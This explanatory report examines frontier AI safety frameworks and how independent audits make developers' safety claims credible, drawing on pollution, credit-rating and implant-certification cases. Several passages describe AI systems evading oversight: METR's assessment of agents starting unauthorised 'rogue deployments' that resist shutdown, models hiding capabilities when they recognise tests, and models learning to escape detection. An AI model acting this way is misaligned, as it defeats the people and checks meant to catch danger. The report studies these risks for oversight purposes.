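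OpenAI also wants several senior people to review the case, each with the power to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If each reviewer had a 60 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw and they worked independently, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. But they share an employer and read the same document, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws. OpenAI would also hold the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews, to give them a stronger reason to care about safety.

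The September guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use. It also described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to staff use, and from staff use to customers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider could measure compliance with that time limit, unlike compliance with "sufficiently minimized".

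### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a firmer commitment. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set out increasingly strict safeguard standards, known as AI Safety Levels. Level 3 safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that attackers with realistic resources could get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards that a more capable model required, it would pause training. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company had not yet defined the safeguards for level 4.

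Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause unilaterally. According to Anthropic's page on the policy, it was rewritten around safety roadmaps and risk reports, which are written assessments of the current risks of the company's systems and the safeguards against them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

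The main reason for such a change is that a pause by one company does not stop the others. If a careful developer stops for a year while equally capable rivals continue, the public faces much the same danger, and the careful developer has less money and influence to reduce it. Anthropic had already used a form of this argument in Version 2.2, where it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same dangerous capability, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

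The argument against this condition is that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause, even if both thought their models too dangerous. An unconditional pledge at least gives one company a reason to stop first and gives outsiders something to hold it to. But a company can withdraw its pledge, as Anthropic did, so a pledge protects less than a law that binds every developer.

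Developers have paused even without an unconditional pledge. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, according to IT之家. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any security incident. Competition therefore doesn't rule out every delay, but these pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A pledge or a law would matter more if making a model safe took a year.

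### What the standards bodies measure

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers only process. It is a management-system standard, a type that *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes as governing how an organisation runs its processes overall. OpenAI mentions ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that inform its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company handles risks under Californian and European law.

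ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, are more relevant to acceptance criteria. Under both, an organisation chooses its risk criteria and compares its findings with them, but neither standard sets an acceptable level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks name specific capabilities but often don't explain how a threshold relates to the severity and likelihood of harm. For example, a threshold of "success on 10 per cent of tasks" can't be compared across cyberattacks and biology unless someone has estimated the harm it would lead to in each.

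The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing harmonised standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. These standards mainly concern high-risk uses such as recruitment software. They address human oversight, which is part of control, but not the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, lists risks and technical and organisational measures to address them. The risks include dangerous misuse and loss of human control, but the framework is guidance and sets no measured limit on either.

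Developers may soon write a common standard themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

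Anthropic came first with 34 per cent overall, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon had 18 per cent, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The researchers also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Best developer | Best practices combined |
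|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

Developers could greatly improve their governance by adopting one another's best practices, but this would help much less with analysing risks and setting limits, where even the combined best practices score only 28 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. None scored above 10 per cent on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent.

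The scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. They also don't show whether a company follows its framework. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework had committed it to share evaluation results. The benchmark comes from earlier work by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and the researchers describe it as aspirational. SaferAI also helped write the G42 framework, which came third. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its framework, from before the company dropped its pledge. The low percentages therefore don't measure how dangerous the companies are. Readers can check the 780 scores, because the researchers published a quotation and a reason for each one.

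Developers leave key actions to their own discretion. Most frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate" for decisions such as pausing development, and senior executives usually make the final decision. No developer scored above 50 per cent for its commitment to stop when safeguards fall short. Four developers reached that score, including xAI, which promised only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

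Revisions have made some commitments vaguer. One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version refers only to "historical rates". A company might make such a change because of something it has learned, but unless it explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether it has just weakened its commitment. Anthropic at least explained at length why it had dropped its pledge.

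### Judging risk by what competitors do

Several developers measure their risk relative to other companies' models. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and that Google DeepMind compares its models with what is widely available. According to AiNews, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first rigorously confirm that circumstances had changed. Similarly, the EU Code doesn't require a company to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

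The comparison makes sense for a single release. If criminals can already download an equally good hacking model, keeping Larkfield's agent from them prevents few break-ins. But as a rule for the whole industry, it can let risk grow without limit. Suppose each new model may be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale. After ten releases, the permitted risk could reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original level. An absolute limit prevents this, but a company that adopts one on its own may lose customers to rivals that don't. Developers therefore have a reason to want the same limit for everyone.

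### Fixed thresholds and flexible ones

Critics of fixed thresholds argue that they go out of date too quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, 16 months after the last major update, because the old one was outdated. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a long-running model, during internal use, failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. International standards usually change even more slowly than company frameworks.

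This is a good reason to let the tests change, but not the limit on acceptable harm. If Larkfield's practice network becomes too easy, testers can replace it with a harder one and recalculate the tiers, while the limit stays at 0.5 break-ins a year. The developer could use the recalculation to loosen the standard, so it needs to publish what it changed and why. The EU Code requires such a record for every framework update, though companies send the framework to the AI Office and don't necessarily publish it.

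The opposite objection is that nobody can enforce a flexible rule. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a promise to "consider" pausing is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause when a model passes a stated score.

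A regulator can avoid this by fixing the consequence and letting the developer choose the method. Larkfield could choose its own safeguards and how to argue that they work, but it could not release the agent until the regulator accepted the argument. Uncertainty would then count against the developer instead of in its favour. The regulator would need enough expertise to reject a weak case, and it might delay useful products by mistake. OpenAI itself has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

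On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on capability. Developers would pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and the first would require them to show that they can reliably monitor the model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own September pause as a reason for common standards. Such a rule would directly link how dangerous a model may be to how well its developer can control it, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open who would enforce it.

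It would also need a measure of capability that works for every company. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln qᵢ)

Here, n is the number of tokens in the text, and qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

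OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models give the same passage the same total probability, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the first could have a perplexity of 8 and the second only 4. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator could solve both problems by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the probability per character instead of per token. This test still wouldn't measure what a model gains from reasoning step by step, which Pachocki also lists as a limit of the measure.

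## Why an outside audit makes a safety claim more credible

Larkfield's claims about its agent may be true, but outsiders can't tell from the company's own documents. Larkfield ran the tests, chose which results to report and will earn more if people believe its claims. A careless rival could publish documents that look just as good.

Whether buyers can verify safety claims also affects how much developers spend on safety. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for real safeguards while careless ones spend less and make similar claims. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay more for the safer product.

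### Why publishing the evidence isn't enough

Larkfield could try to prove its case by publishing all its evidence, but some of it would help attackers. To show that its filter stops most harmful requests, it would have to publish the requests it tried, including the ones that got through. A full description of its monitoring would show criminals what to avoid. Other evidence is commercially valuable, such as training methods, or private, such as customers' conversations.

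If Larkfield publishes only part of the evidence, it can choose the flattering part. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad system 20 per cent of the time. If Larkfield runs ten such tests, and their errors are independent, the chance that a bad system passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Larkfield could then publish only the passes without writing anything false. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

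Even with complete evidence, few hospitals could judge a safety case for an AI agent, and it would be wasteful for each to hire specialists to do it. An auditor can examine the confidential evidence once and publish a conclusion that all of them can use. But the hospitals then have to trust the auditor, so they need to know how often it passes systems that it should fail.

### How much a pass should change people's minds

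Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of a pass. If g is the share of systems that meet the standard, t is the share of good systems that pass and f is the share of bad systems that pass, then:

chance that a system with a pass is good = g × t / (g × t + (1 − g) × f)

Suppose that 70 per cent of systems like Larkfield's meet the standard. Out of 1,000 such systems, 700 are good and 300 are bad. The results depend on who does the assessing (all figures are invented):

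| Assessor | Good systems that pass | Bad systems that pass | Chance that a system with a pass is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 693 of 700 (99%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 72% |
| A strict auditor | 665 of 700 (95%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 92% |
| A lenient auditor | 665 of 700 (95%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 73% |

A pass from the developer raises confidence by only two percentage points, because the developer passes bad systems almost as often as good ones. A pass from the strict auditor raises it by 22 points. The lenient auditor recognises good systems just as well, but its pass raises confidence by only about three points.

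The false-pass rate, f, matters much more here than t, the share of good systems that pass. If the strict auditor passed every good system instead of 95 per cent of them, the chance that a system that passes is good would still be about 92 per cent. If it passed only 5 per cent of bad systems instead of 20, that chance would rise to 98 per cent.

The false-pass rate can be high even when no auditor is corrupt. Suppose Larkfield can hire strict auditors one after another, keep the unfavourable reports secret and publish the first pass. If the auditors' errors are independent, a bad system has a 79 per cent chance of passing at least one of seven audits. The public should then give the published report about as much weight as a lenient auditor's, even though a strict auditor wrote it.

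An audit can also raise g, the share of good systems, if developers fix problems because they expect an auditor to look for them. If g rose from 70 to 85 per cent, a system that passed the strict auditor would have a 96 per cent chance of being good. Researchers have used factories to test whether auditors become stricter when their incentives change, and whether the companies they audit then behave better.

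### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

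But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

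- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

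Towards the end, the colleges also took unannounced repeat measurements at plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had put the readings for 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range. They had apparently made up readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

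For all pollutants together, the results were:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit when measured again | 44% | 39% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows are calculated from the study's estimates, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. The new system thus cut false reports by about 80 per cent. The false-pass rates of 65 and 14 per cent are similar to those of the lenient and strict auditors in the invented example.

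Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, so the difference between the systems did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a reduction of 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

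The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many stayed above the limit. Better information reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

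The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the benefits might fade over time, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

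Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. India's 2025 national audit rules also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But they leave payment to any later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

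### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors became more honest when the plants could no longer choose them and someone might check their work. AI evaluators have some of the same reasons to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues write that developers influence the terms of an assessment, including its publication. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the developer, though this doesn't mean that evaluators invent results.

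The biggest difference between pollution audits and AI audits is that a pollution measurement is easier to repeat. The colleges can return to the same chimney two weeks later, use the same instruments as the auditors, and compare the reading with a numerical limit. An AI audit often ends in a judgement, such as whether a safety case is convincing. To repeat it, a second team would need the same access and perhaps weeks of work, and by then the developer may have changed the system.

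Some parts of an AI audit can be checked by repeating them, as a pollution reading can. Larkfield could keep an exact copy of the audited model and its filters, and a second firm could rerun a random fifth of the tests on that copy. This would catch an auditor who had invented results or run the tests badly, but not one who had chosen the wrong tests.

A regulator could also test the auditor by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat, because pollution varies by itself. For AI, planting a fault may be easier than repeating the audit. For example, a regulator could have Larkfield switch off the filter for one type of request in the auditor's copy. If the auditor missed two of ten such faults, the estimated false-pass rate would be 20 per cent,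 but with so few trials the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 56 per cent. Planted faults might also be easier to find than real ones.

Better incentives also don't help when nobody has the necessary knowledge. Auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution and needed a reason to do it honestly. An honest auditor of AI systems might still pass a dangerous one, for example because the model recognised the tests and hid what it could do. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence that independence reduces bias, but no evidence that today's AI auditors can find the most serious problems.

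Randomly assigning auditors is also easier in a large market. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and 42 audit firms in the first year of the study. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and an auditor may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

### Credit ratings before 2008

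A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Many of these securities got the highest rating, then lost most of their value when house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying.

A bank that wanted to sell a security chose the rating agency and paid its fee. It could ask several agencies what rating to expect and hire the most generous one, so a strict agency risked losing business. The agencies also made honest mistakes, because their models relied on years of rising house prices and underestimated how many loans could fail at once.

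Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that help to separate bias from error, because an honest mistake about house prices would not explain the findings of either. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that had rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

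Lenient credit ratings did so much damage because people relied on them. Financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many investors used ratings in place of their own analysis. Lenient AI audits could do similar damage if a law, an insurer or a government buyer accepted an audit certificate as sufficient proof of safety.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system under European law for years.

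The fraud succeeded mainly because TÜV Rheinland's inspectors saw only what PIP showed them, and less because PIP was TÜV Rheinland's client. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, hid the industrial silicone and presented records that matched the approved design. The certification didn't require anyone to take an implant from a shelf and test the gel. French officials found the unapproved material when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

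In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules, but had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. A certifier could therefore do everything the law routinely required and still miss the fraud. A regulation the EU adopted later that year requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

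Paying the inspectors from a central fund would probably not have exposed PIP, because even an unbiased inspector can't find silicone that someone has moved out of the building. An AI developer could similarly give auditors a version of a system with strong safeguards and sell a different one. To rule this out, auditors need to take their own sample, for example by buying access through an ordinary customer account and comparing the product's behaviour with that of the audited version. They also need some access that the developer doesn't control, such as direct access to the original logs. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest assurance level for audits that can rule out significant deception by the developer, and don't consider such audits feasible yet.

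### When an audit creates false confidence

Critics of auditing argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because people who trust it stop taking precautions. Suppose that a bad system causes five break-ins a year for each hospital that uses it, and a good one causes none. Without an audit, 30 per cent of systems are bad, so a cautious hospital runs its own monitoring, which stops half of the break-ins. If the hospital drops its monitoring once a system has passed an audit, the expected numbers are:

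| Situation | Bad systems among those on offer | Hospital's own monitoring | Expected break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 30% | Yes | 0.75 |
| Pass from the strict auditor | 8% | No | 0.41 |
| Pass from the lenient auditor | 27% | No | 1.33 |

The strict audit makes the hospital safer even though the hospital has become less careful, but the lenient audit leaves it worse off than no audit would. In this example, an audit does more harm than good when its false-pass rate is above about 39 per cent. If the hospital kept its monitoring, even the lenient audit would help slightly.

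A weak audit therefore creates false confidence only if people trust it. In Gujarat, the old audits were very unreliable, but the regulator considered them useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them, so the audits wasted money without misleading the regulator. Investors before 2008 trusted credit ratings, so the errors in those ratings were much more expensive.

Carbon offsets are a newer example. An offset is a credit that lets a company claim someone else's emissions cut. The seller hires an auditor to check the size of the cut. Giles and Coglianese (2025) write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that most of the projects researchers have closely studied greatly exaggerated their benefits. They also examined 95 projects that had overstated their credits on Verra, the largest voluntary registry. Auditors had approved these projects, and two-thirds of Verra's accredited auditors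 had been involved, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the researchers picked those 95 from 2,485 registered projects because they already knew the 95 had overstated their credits. That is a fair criticism of any failure rate calculated from the sample, which shows that many auditors passed bad projects but not what share of bad projects they passed. Verra also told Mongabay that it had suspended four audit firms over their work on rice projects and had started to score auditors on accuracy and consistency.

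The case is relevant to AI because carbon auditors also rely heavily on judgement. Giles counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. If 100 judgements each raised the total by half a per cent and the effects multiplied, the final figure would be about 1.65 times the correct one (1.005¹⁰⁰), although no single judgement would look unreasonable. An AI auditor could introduce a similar bias when deciding which threats to test, how much effort to spend and which failures to count as serious.

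The seller, the registry and the buyer all benefit from more credits, so none of them has much reason to want a strict auditor. Something similar could happen with AI if a developer wanted a passing audit to sell its product and a customer wanted one to satisfy its insurer. The likely victims of a break-in would have no say in choosing the auditor.

Honest auditors are not enough if the standard is bad. Benedict Probst, who led a study of 2,346 carbon projects, told Mongabay that the methods for calculating credits are often flawed even when the audit is sound. An AI auditor who checks a developer against a vague promise has the same problem.

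These failures are reasons to doubt a particular audit, but they don't make a developer's own assurance more trustworthy. A hospital can avoid false confidence by relying on an audit only for what the auditor examined. If a report on Larkfield's agent covers the filter but not the weekend monitoring, the hospital should keep its own staff watching the agent at weekends.

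## How an audit of an AI developer is carried out

An audit's conclusion covers only what the auditor examined, so the developer and the auditor must first agree on which claims the auditor will check and what it may see. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators usually set these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. The auditor then tests the system, reads records, interviews staff, gives the developer a chance to correct mistakes in a draft, and publishes a conclusion.

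### The steps of an audit

The claim "our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. Larkfield could instead make a claim that an auditor can test, such as that, in the version customers get, its filter and monitoring team stop at least nine in ten, every day of the week, of the break-ins the agent could otherwise complete.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also warn of abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, if Larkfield's auditor tests only the product on sale, it will miss the risk from engineers who run the same agent internally without a filter.

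When an auditor checks a fixed list of claims, readers know exactly what was checked, but the auditor may miss a danger that nobody put on the list. OpenAI describes some of its past outside testing as open-ended, meaning that the outside teams used their own methods and arrived at their own claim about a capability. This makes it easier to find unexpected dangers, but harder to compare the results of different teams.

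To test the agent, the auditor then needs access to the exact version that customers use, a copy without the filter, and the agent's chain of thought. To check the company, it needs minutes of safety decisions, records of alerts, training data, a list of what the company's computers have been used for, and people to interview. Some of this material is too sensitive to leave the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read it there under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. If the developer's own model writes the summaries, however, the auditor has to rely on the system it is auditing.

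When an auditor checks records, it should choose its own sample. Suppose Larkfield claims that its staff answer every serious alert within 30 minutes. The auditor picks 60 of the year's serious alerts at random and finds that staff answered all of them on time. By the rule of three, it can be 95 per cent confident that staff answered fewer than about 5 per cent of the year's serious alerts late. The same result would show almost nothing if Larkfield had picked the 60 alerts, because it could have left out the late ones.

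Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Suppose three of Larkfield's 60 engineers know that a colleague skipped a safety test. An auditor that interviews ten engineers at random has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. If Larkfield chooses the ten, the chance could be zero.

The developer then reads a draft. Brundage and colleagues want the developer to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. Larkfield might point out that the auditor tested an old version of the filter, which is a factual correction. It might also ask to replace "failed at weekends" with "could improve at weekends", which would soften the finding without correcting an error. The auditor could publish a list of the requested changes so that readers can see which ones were factual corrections.

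The final report should state the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public might get a summary or a redacted version.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different grounds for it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The third column applies their levels to Larkfield:

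| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it could rule out at Larkfield | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own information, about a particular system | That the version it received fails the agreed tests | Yes, as the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word, about the company as a whole | That the company's own records contradict its claims | A near-term goal |
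| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, about all the relevant systems, processes and risks | Most serious mistakes and omissions, but not a determined deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that the company could not have faked in any way that matters | A deception large enough to change the conclusion | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

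Each level would probably take Larkfield's auditor longer than the one before. Rerunning the filter tests might take two weeks, and comparing a year of alerts with the minutes and with what staff remember might take several months. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to know that it had seen everything, including any training run on rented computers that Larkfield had left off its list, and it cannot establish that in a single visit of any length.

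The levels describe confidence in an audit's findings, not how safe the system is. An audit at any level can find a system safe or dangerous, so a developer that advertised "AAL-2" as a safety rating would be misusing the scale.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR tried out an assessment of whole companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

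Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR also used its own tests, public documents, and the results of an exercise in which testers attacked Anthropic's safeguards from inside the company. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on which confidential facts it could disclose, and wrote the public report.

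METR sorted the evidence under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let an attempt succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

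The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits, for accuracy or to add information. This was more editorial independence than METR had had in its earlier work with developers, but it lists several weaknesses in the process:

- A company could leave without any public notice at any time before it had approved the use of its confidential information.
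- A company could remove or anonymise its confidential information. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced such choices.

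A developer's right to end an assessment quietly can hide unfavourable results. Suppose that auditors begin 1,000 assessments, of which 300 go badly for the developer. Developers stop half of the 300, and also stop 35 of the other 700 for unrelated reasons. Of the 185 stopped assessments, 150, or 81 per cent, were unfavourable. A reader who knew that an assessment had started and produced no report would therefore have good reason to worry, but when a developer ends one quietly, readers don't know that it started. An auditor could solve this by announcing each assessment on the day it begins.

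### A post that OpenAI had to approve

METR had weaker publication rights when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and obtained the widely varying time horizons described earlier. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the results. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports that their review did not change its conclusions or tone.

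But the contract gave OpenAI more power than that understanding did. METR could publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on information that was still private. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

In this case OpenAI's power to block publication covered some of the most important evidence. METR took some reassurance from incidents of misbehaviour that OpenAI had found and shared with it, because a company that catches and reports small problems is more likely to catch large ones. If the same confidential records had alarmed METR, OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing that conclusion. Readers can't know whether an alarming post would have appeared, so the reassuring one is less valuable to them, even if OpenAI never considered using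 its power.

METR also wants more than access to a finished model. It thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot show whether a model that misbehaves less has improved or has only learned to escape detection, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

Evaluators can sometimes test a model without the developer's permission. METR lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, and it wrote three of them without the developer's involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The developer has no say over publication of an independent test, but the evaluator can't see how the company trains and monitors its models.

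### Reviews of a developer's own risk report

An outsider can also review the developer's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that argued, among other things, that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk could still be very low even if Anthropic's argument is inadequate.

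Anthropic gave METR some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence out of the public report.

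SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

A review of this kind needs less time and access than an investigation, and it can show where the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. But the developer chooses the evidence. If Larkfield's risk report left out a failed test, a reviewer who read only the report and its supporting documents would probably never learn of it.

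### Eleven weeks of data from inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November.

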